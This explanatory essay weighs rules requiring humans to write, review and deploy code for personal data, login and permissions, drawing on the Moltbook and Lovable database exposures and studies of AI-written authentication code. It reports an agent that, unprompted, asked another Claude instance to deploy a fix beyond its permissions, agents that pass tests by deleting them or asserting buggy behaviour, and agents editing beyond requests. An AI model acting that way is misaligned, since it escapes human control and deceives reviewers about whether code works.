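# Requiring humans to write, review and deploy code that touches personal data, authentication and permissions

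## What the rule asks of people, and which code it covers

A human-only rule for sensitive code is a proposed safeguard in software development. It requires people, not AI systems, to write, review and deploy the parts of a program that handle personal data (information relating to an identifiable person), authentication (checking the identity of a user or program, for example with a password) or authorization (deciding what an authenticated user or program may see or do). AI tools may still work on the rest of the program.

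The proposal responds to a rapid change in how companies produce software. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude, the company's AI model, writes about 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Much of this kind of work comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and propose changes with little step-by-step direction. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for programmers, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers let their agents proceed without confirming each action.

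The rule requires people to write, review and deploy certain code. Each of those verbs has more than one possible meaning, and a company could interpret one strictly and another loosely.

### From writing to deployment

Most teams move a change through similar steps. On GitHub, a widely used site for storing and sharing code, a developer or an agent creates a branch, which is an isolated copy to work in, and saves edits there as commits. The next step is a pull request, which proposes the changes for review before they join the main version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, colleagues comment line by line, automated checks build the program and run its tests, and the branch merges into the main version once the required reviews and checks are in place. Deployment then puts the new version into use by real users. Depending on the company, either a person starts the deployment or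 the merge triggers it automatically.

The strictest reading of the requirement that humans write the code allows no AI text at all. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found 118 with rules on AI use by contributors. One of them, copyparty, tells contributors not to use AI when writing code. PostgREST goes further and forbids anything created with the assistance of AI tools, which seems to cover even code that a person typed entirely by hand after getting advice from an AI tool.

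A looser reading lets a developer use AI suggestions after retyping or editing them. Typst, another of the projects, refuses contributions that "were implemented by an AI model". It is unclear whether that wording covers a developer who asks a chatbot how to build a login form and types out the answer with new variable names. Retyping might slow a person down enough to notice a mistake, but it doesn't fix the flaws they miss. It therefore makes sense to call code AI-written whenever a model produced its text, even if a person edited it afterwards.

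The loosest reading accepts any code that a person can explain. Ghostty tells people who cannot explain their changes without AI help not to contribute, and Docusaurus expects authors to be able to explain every line. Under these policies, a model may write the whole change as long as the contributor understands it. A reviewer can test that understanding with questions, but often cannot tell from finished code who or what typed it. This reading is also closer to common practice. Hora and Robbes found that 74% of the policies they studied require a human in the loop, while 22% discourage AI use. But those policies cover contributions of every kind, so the percentages are weak evidence about what would suit a login system.

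The rule needs to state separately whether it covers tests, because reserving login code for people but letting an agent write the tests leaves a gap. OWASP advises developers to write authentication and authorization tests by hand, because agents sometimes make a failing test suite pass by deleting tests or asserting that the buggy behaviour is correct. If one agent wrote both the login code and its tests, passing tests provide no independent assurance that the code works.

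At the review stage, reading a change and approving it are separate acts. A person can read closely and leave comments without being able to block the merge, or click "approve" without reading. GitHub shows missing approvals as blockers to a merge, according to its *Pull requests*, and a team can make approvals compulsory through its repository settings, but the software records only the click, not how carefully the person read the change. OWASP defines an approval as indicating that the developer has reviewed and understood the change, and does not accept an AI reviewer's approval as a substitute. *Security*, guidance from the UK government's environment department, Defra, requires a second reviewer for "security-critical paths".

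Clinton describes a more selective arrangement at Anthropic. Several AI agents, each with a narrow focus, review every pull request, and the company reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Some whole codebases still strictly require human approval. Elsewhere, people review a risk-weighted sample of the automated approvals after the fact, which is a form of human review but not human approval of the change.

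If a person must start each deployment, nothing is released while that person is absent or has doubts. If the person only has a veto, the release goes ahead unless they object, so the safeguard depends on their hearing about the change in time and knowing enough to stop it. Automation can blur this distinction. GitHub's *Pull requests documentation* lists a setting that merges a pull request automatically once it meets all requirements. If merging also triggers deployment, the last reviewer to approve in effect starts the release, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

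An incident at Anthropic shows why the rule has to apply to the action itself. The company has an agent that investigates production failures. It can read logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it cannot deploy a fix. Clinton reports that after a model upgrade, this agent messaged another Claude instance over Slack, unprompted, and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that safeguards should restrict what an agent can access and do, including its access to other agents, and rely less on a model's instructions.

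### Three kinds of covered code

Code for personal data, authentication and authorization gets special treatment because a small error in it can expose every user at once while the software goes on working normally. According to a security blog post from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, code that fails to build is caught immediately, while incorrect code that passes the automated checks goes unnoticed. A missing permission check is an error of the second kind. It produces no error message, customers can still see their own records, and a person who can now see everyone else's is unlikely to complain.

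Authentication flaws can occur in code that is not an obvious place to look for them, such as a video uploader. The Irish Data Protection Commission traced a breach at Facebook to a video upload function, deployed in July 2017, and to "View As", a feature that showed users their own page as others would see it. The breach involved user tokens, coded identifiers that verify a user and control access to features and personal data. Over two weeks in 2018, intruders got into around 29 million accounts, according to Reuters' *Meta hit with €251m fine for Facebook data breach, says Irish regulator* (2024).

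In Australia, the communications regulator alleges that a coding error in 2018 disabled the access controls on an interface that the telecoms company Optus no longer used but had left open to the internet. TechRepublic's *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures* summarises court documents in which the regulator claims that Optus fixed the error on its main site in August 2021 but missed the same error on a subdomain. The 2022 breach exposed the data of 9.5 million people. In a separate action, announced in OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner takes civil penalty action against Optus*, the privacy regulator alleges that Optus failed for nearly three years to take reasonable steps to protect that information.

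These errors are evidence of how much harm such code can do and how long a flaw can go unnoticed. They date from before AI coding tools were widely used, so they don't show whether a model would have done worse than the programmers.

Access-control flaws are also common. They rank first in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on data from more than 2.8 million applications. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had a weakness of this type. Authentication failures rank seventh, and OWASP thinks standardized frameworks are helping to prevent them. Some institutions had already concluded that ordinary developers should write as little of this code as possible, whatever tools they use. The University of Michigan tells its programmers, "Never implement your own authentication system," and directs them to use the central one.

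A project that uses an existing login system still has to write a lot of security code of its own, and that code is scattered through the codebase. For *Security Is More Than a Library Call*, Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) spent about six months marking the security code by hand in nine large open-source Java systems, which total about 2.1 million lines. Code for access control, their term for authentication and authorization together, appeared in about 14% of files on average and in nearly 40% in the most affected system. Typically, it was a single line that fetched a user's credentials or checked a permission. Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large datasets, uses the established authentication protocol Kerberos, but its own additional token code appears in 418 files.

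A rule covering only a folder called "login" would miss most single-line permission checks, while a rule covering every file with a permission check might take in a third of the codebase. Some organisations have published tiers, which are classes of code with their own requirements, as one way to define what is covered.

### Four example changes

Four small changes to an imaginary online shop make the differences between rules easier to see.

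Somebody wants phone numbers added to the customer export, a file of customer records that staff can download. Phone numbers are personal data. The edit may only add one name to a list of fields, and it will do exactly what was requested. No automated test is likely to check whether everyone who receives the file should have the phone numbers.

The code that controls how long a password-reset link stays valid is authentication code. The shop wants its links to last longer because customers complain that they expire. The site generates a random token, puts it in a link and emails it to the customer, who opens the link and chooses a new password. OWASP's *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet* recommends that each token work once, belong to one user and expire "after an appropriate period", but it doesn't specify a number of hours. A developer or an agent can extend the period by changing one number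 in the code, which gives anyone who gets into a customer's old email longer to take over the account.

Letting support staff open customer accounts involves both authorization and personal data, and it is the most dangerous of the four. A security tester at LevelBlue writes of being able to abuse such impersonation features "more often than not" to take over arbitrary accounts. That is one practitioner's experience, but Microsoft reports that attackers often target support agents' accounts, and it gives its own support staff separate identities for support work.

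The rule does not cover recolouring a button, but somebody still has to confirm that the change does nothing else. Agents routinely edit files beyond the request, and OWASP says the most common review failure in work with agents is that reviewers focus on the requested change and miss the extra edits. A pull request titled "make checkout button green" could also change a permission check.

A change that handles personal data by accident is harder to classify. Suppose a developer investigating a fault in the shop's orders adds a line that writes each order to a log, the running record that programs keep for debugging. Each order includes the customer's email address, which CERT's *FIO13-J. Do not log sensitive information outside a trust boundary*, a coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University, counts as sensitive information. If the requirement for human work covers only code whose purpose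 is to handle personal data, it doesn't apply to the logging line. If it covers any code through which personal data passes, it does apply, provided that somebody notices what an order contains.

The Home Office's *Securing application logging* points out that an object that is safe to log in full today may start to leak data when somebody adds a new field to it later. Someone who adds an email field, for example, can then expose personal data without touching the logging code, which was safe when it was written. The Home Office recommends logging only specific fields.

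Very large companies have made this kind of logging mistake. In 2018, a bug at Twitter wrote users' passwords to an internal log before the system had masked them (Fortune, 2018). At Facebook, employees built applications that logged unencrypted passwords, and thousands of staff could search the logs (KrebsOnSecurity, 2019). Some of the records went back to 2012. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) later fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €91 million for inadvertently storing passwords without encryption.

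### Keeping data away from AI is a different rule

Many organisations forbid staff to put personal data into AI tools. Coding assistants send open files, terminal output and other context to the company that runs the model, and OWASP warns that this material may include personal data. The ban governs what a tool reads, and people easily confuse it with a rule on what a tool may write. Defra has guidance on both. Developers must set their assistants to skip files that hold passwords and other secrets, and people must review the code that the assistants produce.

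Requiring humans to write this code is separate from forbidding staff to send personal data to an AI provider, and a team can obey one rule while breaking the other. An agent could build the customer export using made-up customers, so that no personal data reaches the provider, but a model would still have written code that will handle real people's phone numbers. Or a developer could write the export by hand and paste a real customer's record into a chatbot to ask why the columns don't line up. Running the model on the company's own machines would fix much of the chatbot problem, but it wouldn't change who wrote the export.

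### A simple model of what the rule is for

A rough formula connects the human requirements to the losses they are meant to prevent:

*expected loss from a change = chance of a serious flaw × chance that all checks miss it × harm if it ships*

This simplification assumes that each change has at most one serious flaw and measures every kind of harm, including loss of privacy, in money. Having people write the code should make a flaw less likely, and review should make it less likely that a flaw gets through. Controlled deployment should reduce the harm, for example by releasing the change to a small share of users first and withdrawing it at the first sign of trouble.

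Here is the formula at work on the support-access change. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Chance of a serious flaw | Chance all checks miss it | Harm if it ships | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 2% | 25% | $4,000,000 | $20,000 |
| A person writes the code | 1% | 25% | $4,000,000 | $10,000 |
| A second person reviews it | 2% | 10% | $4,000,000 | $8,000 |
| A person controls a gradual release | 2% | 25% | $1,000,000 | $5,000 |
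| All of these | 1% | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

If the button has the same 2% and 25% but a harm of $2,000, the expected loss is $10, which is the most that human attention could save. The argument for treating some code differently therefore works even if AI writes login code and button code equally well, because it depends on the size of the harm and how easily the flaw goes unnoticed. The argument for having humans *write* the code also depends on people producing fewer serious flaws than current models, which is an assumption in the table.

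The formula also makes the measures look more separate than they are. An extra reviewer who shares the author's blind spots may catch almost nothing new, which would leave the 25% unchanged. Anthropic gives this as one reason for using several narrow review agents instead of a single general one. Total loss also depends on the number of changes. Clinton says Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021 to 2025. If the loss per change stayed the same, eight times as many changes would mean eight times the total loss. The increase would probably be larger if the same few people had to read every change, because tired reviewers miss things and people tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which is known as automation bias.

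## The Moltbook data exposure

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. At the end of January 2026, security researchers found that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. The site had launched a few days earlier, according to Techzine's *Moltbook database exposes 35,000 emails and 1.5 million API keys*. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had written on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook." He said he had supplied a vision for the architecture and AI had built it. By that account, a model wrote all the code, including the code that handled login credentials, private messages and email addresses.

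### What was open, and for how long

The most detailed account is Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a disclosure by the cloud security company whose researchers reported the fault. They browsed the site as ordinary visitors. Within minutes they found the address of Moltbook's database, and a key to it, in the JavaScript that the site sends to every browser. Without logging in, they used the key to request agents' names and secret credentials, and the database returned them. Error messages gave away the names of other tables, and a query about the database's structure supplied the rest. Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records, including these:

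| Data | Number | What a stranger could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' login credentials | About 1.5 million | Take over any agent's account |
| Owners' personal information | More than 17,000 people | See private email addresses |
| Sign-ups for a planned product | 29,631 email addresses | Read the whole list |
| Private conversations between agents | 4,060 | Read them, including some passwords to other services |

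The figure of 1.5 million agents overstates how many people the exposure affected, because about 17,000 owners controlled them all. The number of exposed email addresses is less clear, because Wiz reports 35,000 in its headline, but the owners and sign-ups total more than 46,000. Many owners may have had no address on file.

Outsiders could also write to the database, which Wiz confirmed by editing a live post. Because the site's readers are AI agents, an intruder could have planted instructions in posts for thousands of agents to read.

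Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook finished closing it at 01:00, just under three hours later. Moltbook made the repair in four rounds, first securing the tables of agents, owners and site administrators, then messages, votes and some others. Wiz found that it could still edit posts, and Moltbook blocked that too. Six minutes later Wiz found three more open tables, one of which held the 29,631 addresses. The disclosure does not include a start date for the exposure, but if the tables were open from launch, it lasted for days.

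Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same fault, as 404 Media reported in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. O'Reilly told 404 Media that he had contacted Schlicht about a vulnerability and offered to help patch it. According to O'Reilly, Schlicht replied that he was "just going to give everything to AI" and asked O'Reilly to send whatever he had. Schlicht did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment. If O'Reilly's account is accurate, Schlicht meant to leave security repairs to the AI as well.

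### How a missing setting opened the database

On many websites, the browser sends requests to a server, which checks what the user may see. Only the server has the database password. Moltbook used Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases and lets browsers query them directly, so the database itself has to check permissions.

The browser needs a key to reach the database, and by design, any visitor can find that key in the page's code. Supabase describes its publishable key as safe to expose online because it identifies the application, not the person using it. A user who signs in gets a separate token that identifies them to the database. Supabase assigns requests from signed-out visitors to a role called `anon` and requests from signed-in users to `authenticated`.

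PostgreSQL then checks grants, which determine whether a role may perform an operation, such as reading or deleting, on a table. It also applies row-level security, which uses conditions called policies to determine which rows the operation can reach. Supabase's *Row Level Security* compares a policy to a filter added to every query.

Suppose the imaginary online shop keeps its customers in this table:

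| user_id | name | phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amara | 555-0101 |
| 2 | Ben | 555-0102 |

Two statements would let customers read their own row and nobody else's:

```sql
alter table customers enable row level security;

create policy "customers read their own row"
  on customers for select to authenticated
  using ( auth.uid() = user_id );
```

Here `auth.uid()` is the ID of the signed-in user. If both roles have a grant to read the table, a request for every customer produces these results:

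| Who asks | Row-level security off | On, but no policy | On, with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed-out visitor | Both rows | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ben, signed in | Both rows | Nothing | Ben's row |

Row-level security is off for a new table unless a person or tool turns it on. At the time, Supabase's default settings also let both roles read, insert, change and delete data in every new table of the standard public section. If these defaults were left unchanged, a new table was open to anyone with the public key. Wiz found that Moltbook lacked row-level security, which is the defence that makes the public key safe. According to 404 Media, two SQL statements would have protected the agents' credentials.

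Leaving row-level security off, like omitting other permission checks, breaks nothing that users can see. A developer who turns it on but forgets to write a policy notices at once, because the page comes up empty.

### The same fault at Lovable

Ten months earlier, the same gap had turned up in apps made with Lovable, a service that builds software from a description in ordinary language. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), by Matt Palmer, who worked at the competing company Replit, describes the discovery. By altering one query on a Lovable-built site called Linkable, Palmer could download its whole user table, including about 500 email addresses. He and a colleague then wrote a script that tried the same method on the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. It worked on 170 of them, or about 10%. Some exposed phone numbers, payment details or API keys, the secret strings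 that let programs use paid services.

Palmer had a commercial interest in a rival's failure, but his numbers are specific and he gave Lovable the details two months before publishing. The 10% may be too low for those projects, because the script checked only homepages and never logged in. The figure also comes from showcased apps from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to apps that today's models build.

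Lovable added a security scanner in April 2025. Palmer objected that it checked only whether a table had an access policy, not whether the policy was correct. When he went back to Linkable in May, the site had a faulty row-level security policy. It seemed to work for signed-in users, but when he removed the part of the request that identified him as signed in, the restrictions disappeared. He could even add a record marked as paid without paying.

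The official entry for the flaw, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. It also records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Customers who may never have heard of row-level security would then have to check that the data is protected.

### Would human work have caught it?

Having a person write Moltbook's code might not have prevented the exposure, because someone who doesn't know that Supabase tables are open by default will leave out the same two statements that the model did. Developers made comparable mistakes before AI coding tools existed. *Betrayed by the Guardian* (2020), a study of parental-control software, examined 153 Android apps, of which 115 stored data in Firebase, a similar service from Google. Eight had insecure database settings, and two of those exposed children's names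 and phone numbers.

The rate of about 7% (8 out of 115) is not directly comparable to Lovable's 10%, because the studies examined different products with different tests, five years apart. Moltbook can't show whether a human author would have reduced the risk either, since it is a single site that attracted researchers because it was famous. Answering that question would require checking similar sites, some written by people and some by AI, for the same fault. The incident shows that an AI-built site can reach the public with its permission checks missing.

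A person might also have avoided the fault by luck, because Supabase already enabled row-level security by default for tables created by hand in its dashboard. Tables created through code did not get that protection automatically.

A reviewer who was familiar with Supabase had a better chance of catching the exposure, provided they asked who could read each table. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (2026), by Koul, Moss and colleagues at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a similar catch. An AI tool recommended making a project's file storage public on the grounds that every company does it, and offered a secure alternative only after the team firmly refused. But teams can report only the mistakes they notice.

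Reading the code change alone would have been less reliable, because the definition of an unprotected table looks complete. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examined security defects in Chromium OS, an operating system whose developers must review every change. Reviewers had caught 8 of the 66 access-control defects in the sample and all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which a reader can spot in a single line. The study collected the caught and missed defects in different ways, so 58 out of 66 is not a general miss rate. Still, the contrast suggests that reviewers struggle with faults they can recognise only by knowing the code around the change.

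Human control of deployment would have helped only if the person had tested the site before launching it. Wiz ran the useful test by copying the public key, signing out and requesting each table. A program can run it too. Supabase tells developers to write tests for every table that try to read, insert, change and delete data as different users, and confirm that the database refuses when it should. A gradual launch would also have limited the number of accounts at risk while the fault remained.

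### A missing rule gives an edit trigger nothing to detect

If Moltbook had let AI write most of the site but required a person to handle every edit to permission code, the agents table could still have gone live unprotected. The change that created the table could have contained only column names and data types, with no permission code to trigger the requirement. A requirement triggered by file location has the same gap if the table's definition is outside the protected folders.

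The problem extends beyond databases. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes an app in which an AI agent added a key check to a new group of functions but left 11 older functions without it. Human review triggered by edits would have covered only the new check, which was fine. In their audit of 200 AI-built apps, Deng and colleagues attributed more than half of the flaws to security requirements that users had not stated in their requests.

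Moltbook's repair would have had the same problem. The first fix added protection to three tables, so a rule requiring review of edits would have applied. A reviewer could have correctly approved that change and still left the messages, votes and 29,631 email addresses exposed, because the fix did not cover them.

A broader trigger would work better. A rule requiring a person to handle any change that stores personal data or login credentials would have covered the creation of the owners and agents tables. Reviewers would have more work, though, and would still have to notice what was missing.

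Another approach is to inspect the database itself rather than its edit history. Supabase's automated check *RLS Disabled in Public* reports an error for any public table without row-level security, whoever or whatever created it. But the check cannot detect a badly designed policy. Moltbook kept each agent's public name and secret credential in the same row, so a policy that let everyone read agents' profiles would have passed the check and still exposed the credentials. A person who understood what the columns held could have spotted the problem.

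In April 2026, Supabase (2026) announced that new tables would start closed to browsers. This became the default for new projects on 30 May and was scheduled to extend to existing projects on 30 October, but tables that already existed would keep their old permissions. The company said that people used to review each change to a database's structure and turn on row-level security as they went, whereas agents now create many tables without anyone reviewing them.

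With the new default, forgetting to grant a permission visibly breaks the app instead of exposing the data. Opening a table also takes an explicit line of code, which an edit trigger can detect. The weak point is the error message for a missing grant, which includes the statement that would fix the problem so that agents can correct it themselves. In Supabase's example, that statement lets signed-out visitors read the table. An agent that runs it without turning on row-level security would recreate part of Moltbook's fault, although a reviewer could now see and question the line that granted access.

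## Tests of authentication code written by AI

Researchers have tried to measure how often AI gets security code wrong by giving several AI tools the same task and checking the results, since a single site like Moltbook can't show this. The case for a human-only rule also depends on people making fewer mistakes on that task, which is harder to test, and few researchers have tried.

### Twenty login systems

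In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (July 2026), Singh, Mahajan and colleagues asked five set-ups of AI coding assistants to build a login system for a small website. The set-ups were GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT 5.3, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the free tier of Cursor, for which they name no model.

Each site needed a landing page, a registration page, a login page and a dashboard for signed-in users. The researchers made the request in four ways:

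- The basic prompt described the site and did not mention security.
- The "secure" prompt was the same text, except that it asked for a "secure and clean" system instead of just a "clean" one.
- The NIST prompt added a page of guidelines on passwords, login attempts and sessions, taken from the login standard of NIST, the US standards agency.
- For the repeat prompt, the researchers gave the guidelines to the assistant again, told it to list which ones its earlier code met, and told it to fix the rest.

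They then read the code by hand, looking for 34 protections, and gave one point for each complete protection and half a point for each partial one. They also attacked the running sites by guessing passwords, reusing copied cookies and submitting forged forms. The table shows how many of the five set-ups had some of the main protections.

| Protection | Basic | "Secure" | NIST | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
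| Blocks database commands typed into a form | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong password hashing | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Locks an account after repeated wrong passwords | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ends a session after inactivity | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Rejects forms forged by another site | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

All the assistants handled the database safely without a reminder, but they tended to leave out protections that the site needs only when somebody misuses it. Asking for a "secure" system changed little, and only Copilot with Sonnet 4.6 responded with an account lockout and an inactivity limit. The page of guidelines made a much bigger difference.

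The study supports its main conclusion, that these tools did not produce secure login code by default. It is weaker evidence about which tool is best, because it tested only one site for each combination of tool and prompt, and the same tool might do better or worse on a second try. Many respectable sites also lack some of the 34 items, such as a CAPTCHA after a failed login. The forged-form test targeted a change-password page, which none of the published prompts requested.

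No human programmers did the task, so the results can't show whether people would have remembered the lockout. The sites also had no password-reset page, so the study doesn't cover a change like the imaginary shop's longer-lasting reset links.

### What the missing protections let an attacker do

A well-built site stores a hash of each customer's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that nobody can directly turn back into the password. When a customer logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the database therefore has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match.

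With the basic prompt, Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 hashed passwords with SHA, a family of very fast hash functions. That speed also lets a thief test guesses quickly, so better functions for passwords, such as Argon2 and PBKDF2, are deliberately slow. There are about 309 million possible passwords of six lowercase letters, few enough to hash all of them in advance. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports recovering one such password from its SHA-256 hash in a hundredth of a millisecond by looking it up in a table. Adding a different random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing makes such tables useless.

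In an example from *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), Perplexity wrote code that used plain-text passwords, while CodeWhisperer, given the same prompt, wrote code that hashed them. If plain-text passwords are stolen, the thief can also try them on email and bank accounts, since people reuse passwords.

If a site never locks accounts, an attacker who hasn't stolen the database can still use a program to try passwords on the login page, including ones leaked from other sites, until one works. The NIST guidelines in the study suggest a maximum of 100 consecutive failed login attempts.

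The inactivity limit protects customers who are already signed in. After a login, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every request so the customer doesn't have to log in again. Anyone with a copy of that cookie can act as the customer. If the session never expires, a customer who forgets to log out on a library computer leaves the account open to whoever sits down next.

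Browsers send cookies automatically, which makes forged requests possible. Suppose Ben is signed in to the shop and opens a malicious page in another tab. A hidden form on that page can send the shop a request to change his email address, and his browser may attach his cookie. The usual defence is a secret token in every genuine form. Antigravity and Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 didn't add one under any of the four prompts. The guidelines didn't include these tokens, but they recommended a cookie setting that blocks many forged requests, and both tools added it.

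### How much a better prompt helps

If a page of guidelines fixes most of the gaps, a company might get safer login code by improving its prompts instead of banning AI. Results from other experiments are mixed.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, November 2026) is the largest test. Andročec wrote 100 specifications for web applications and had both Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) build each one twice, once with a paragraph of security requirements at the end of the prompt and once without. The requirements covered password hashing, access control and cookies, among other things. Automated scanners reported 35% fewer problems in the applications built with the paragraph, and the reduction was similar for both tools. High-severity warnings about the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

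Most of the improvement was in settings such as security headers and cookie options. The security paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages the applications relied on, and those packages had security warnings of their own. Andročec compared 38 pairs of applications that didn't need user accounts. The agents included a login or session package in 17 of the applications built without the security paragraph and in 36 of those built with it. Asking for security can therefore produce unnecessary authentication code, and under a human-only rule a person would have to write that code or notice that it should be removed.

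In their main experiment, Blain and Noiseux tested seven older or smaller models, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout, and found flaws in 44% of the answers to authentication prompts. That figure may be too high, because they used a detection tool from a security company they founded, and it flagged far more than the other tools they tried. In another test, telling five models to follow good security practice lowered the overall share of flawed code only from 64.8% to 60.8%, though authentication code improved somewhat more than memory handling.

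It is also unclear whether AI is unusually bad at writing authentication code. Blain and Noiseux's 44% figure for authentication is lower than the 55.8% average across all the kinds of code in their experiment. But *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which tested five open models, found that prompts with authentication keywords were 6.8 times as likely as low-risk prompts to produce linked security failures. Both results can be true, because Blain and Noiseux compared authentication with other dangerous tasks, such as managing memory in C.

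Asking a model to repair its code can introduce new problems that a fixed checklist may miss. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 security-sensitive tasks. Scanners found no problems in 54% of the first drafts from Opus 4.8, 47% from Sonnet 4.6 and 35% from Sonnet 5, so the newer Sonnet did worse than the older one. After the models revised their code using the scanners' results, the scanners found no problems in 65% to 75% of it. But 15% to 22% of all repairs introduced a new type of problem. The repeat prompt in the login study could also have introduced new problems without lowering any scores.

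Adding security requirements to the prompt can also make programs less likely to work. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports results on a set of 28 tasks from BaxBench, a benchmark that runs real attacks on AI-written server programs. Without security requirements, 26 programs worked, and 17 of those withstood the attacks. With them, 21 worked, and 18 of those withstood the attacks. The secure share of working programs rose from 65% to 86%, but only one more program was secure and five fewer worked.

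### Permission checks in whole applications

The login study barely covers authorization, since its sites had only one kind of user and one protected page. General scanners don't fill the gap. They are good at spotting patterns, such as text from a form going straight into a database command. Arlindo L. (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, points out that authorization is instead a matter of who may act on what. In one of the paper's examples, a page requires the visitor to log in and then returns an invoice without checking that it belongs to them.

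In the imaginary shop, Ben could read Amara's invoice by changing the invoice number in the web address. The code has a login check and runs without errors. A scanner could detect the missing permission check only if it had the shop's rules about invoices.

Deng and colleagues audited 200 AI-built applications that were live on the internet. AI auditors searched the code for flaws, and two researchers confirmed each one by checking the code and the running site. Broken access control was the most common problem, affecting 64% of the applications, and 51.5% had authentication failures. In one application, the login code looked up an account by its email address and let the visitor in without checking a password. The code included a comment to add the check later and "For now, just log them in."

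These rates reflect how the applications were built as much as the models used. AI had written at least 90% of the code in every application sampled, and many people who build software this way have little programming experience. There was no matching group of applications written by people.

The same team also tested newer models. They took 70 of the flaws they had found, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They used three versions of GPT-5.6 and ran each combination of flaw and settings three times.

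| Model and prompt | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Luna (weakest), short prompt | 39.5% |
| Terra (middle), short prompt | 25.7% |
| Sol (strongest), short prompt | 26.2% |
| Terra, told to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Terra, told the code must be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Terra, detailed technical prompt | 45.7% |

These flaw rates come only from tasks that had already gone wrong once, so they don't show how common flaws are in general, and they don't separate permission flaws from others. The results suggest that a stronger model helps only up to a point. The detailed technical prompt did worst, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less of its own judgment about security. This weakens the case for relying on expert developers to get safe code simply by writing more precise requests.

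The phrase about production seems to have helped a great deal here, but every site in the login study was missing several protections even though the basic prompt also asked for "production-ready" code. The two studies used different models and different tests. Deng and colleagues checked whether one known flaw returned, while the login study checked for 34 protections. In 90 of the 434 runs where a flaw returned, the agent acknowledged the risk but left the insecure code in place.

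Agents can also damage existing security code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) describes an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet that introduced a vulnerability when asked to restore the code that redirects users at login and logout in Buildbot, a tool for building and testing software. That model is now old, but the task is more like ordinary maintenance than building a new site is.

### Comparing AI with people

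*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, September 2026) is the best recent comparison of AI models with human programmers. The researchers collected 787,562 functions (small units of code) from public projects in Python, Java and C. They gave AI models each function's description and asked for a new version, then used a scanner to check both versions for security problems.

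Most of the models in the main comparison are old. In Python, the scanner flagged 5.6% of the functions written by humans and 8.0% of those from GPT-3.5 Turbo. In Java, the figures were 3.0% and 8.2%. The results for C were closer, and human code had more high-severity problems, mostly because of memory-handling mistakes.

The researchers also tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 difficult tasks. The scanner flagged 30.2% of the model's functions and 22.7% of the human-written ones.

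| Language | Any security warning: human | Any security warning: Opus 4.8 | High severity: human | High severity: Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

Only the Python differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. The choice of tasks probably made the AI look worse than it is, because the researchers picked tasks on which at least two older models had made similar mistakes, but didn't pick any because people had made mistakes on them. The human code also had an advantage because it came from published projects where others may have reviewed and corrected it, while the model wrote its version in one attempt from a short description.

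The study gives no separate results for authentication or permissions, and its nearest figures concern secrets. Among the Java functions, the scanner found 784 cases of passwords or keys written into the code in the human functions and about 1,700 in those from GPT-3.5 Turbo. It found 3,736 cases of sensitive information being written to logs, the mistake in the shop's debugging example, in the human functions and 6,915 in the model's. The scanner would rarely detect a missing permission check, because it examined each function on its own and had no information about who was supposed to use it.

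*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes a 2023 user study by Perry and colleagues, in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. This is worrying because someone who trusts the code has less reason to check it. But the assistants of that time mostly suggested short pieces of code, and another user study, by Sandoval and colleagues, reached a partly conflicting conclusion, according to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026).

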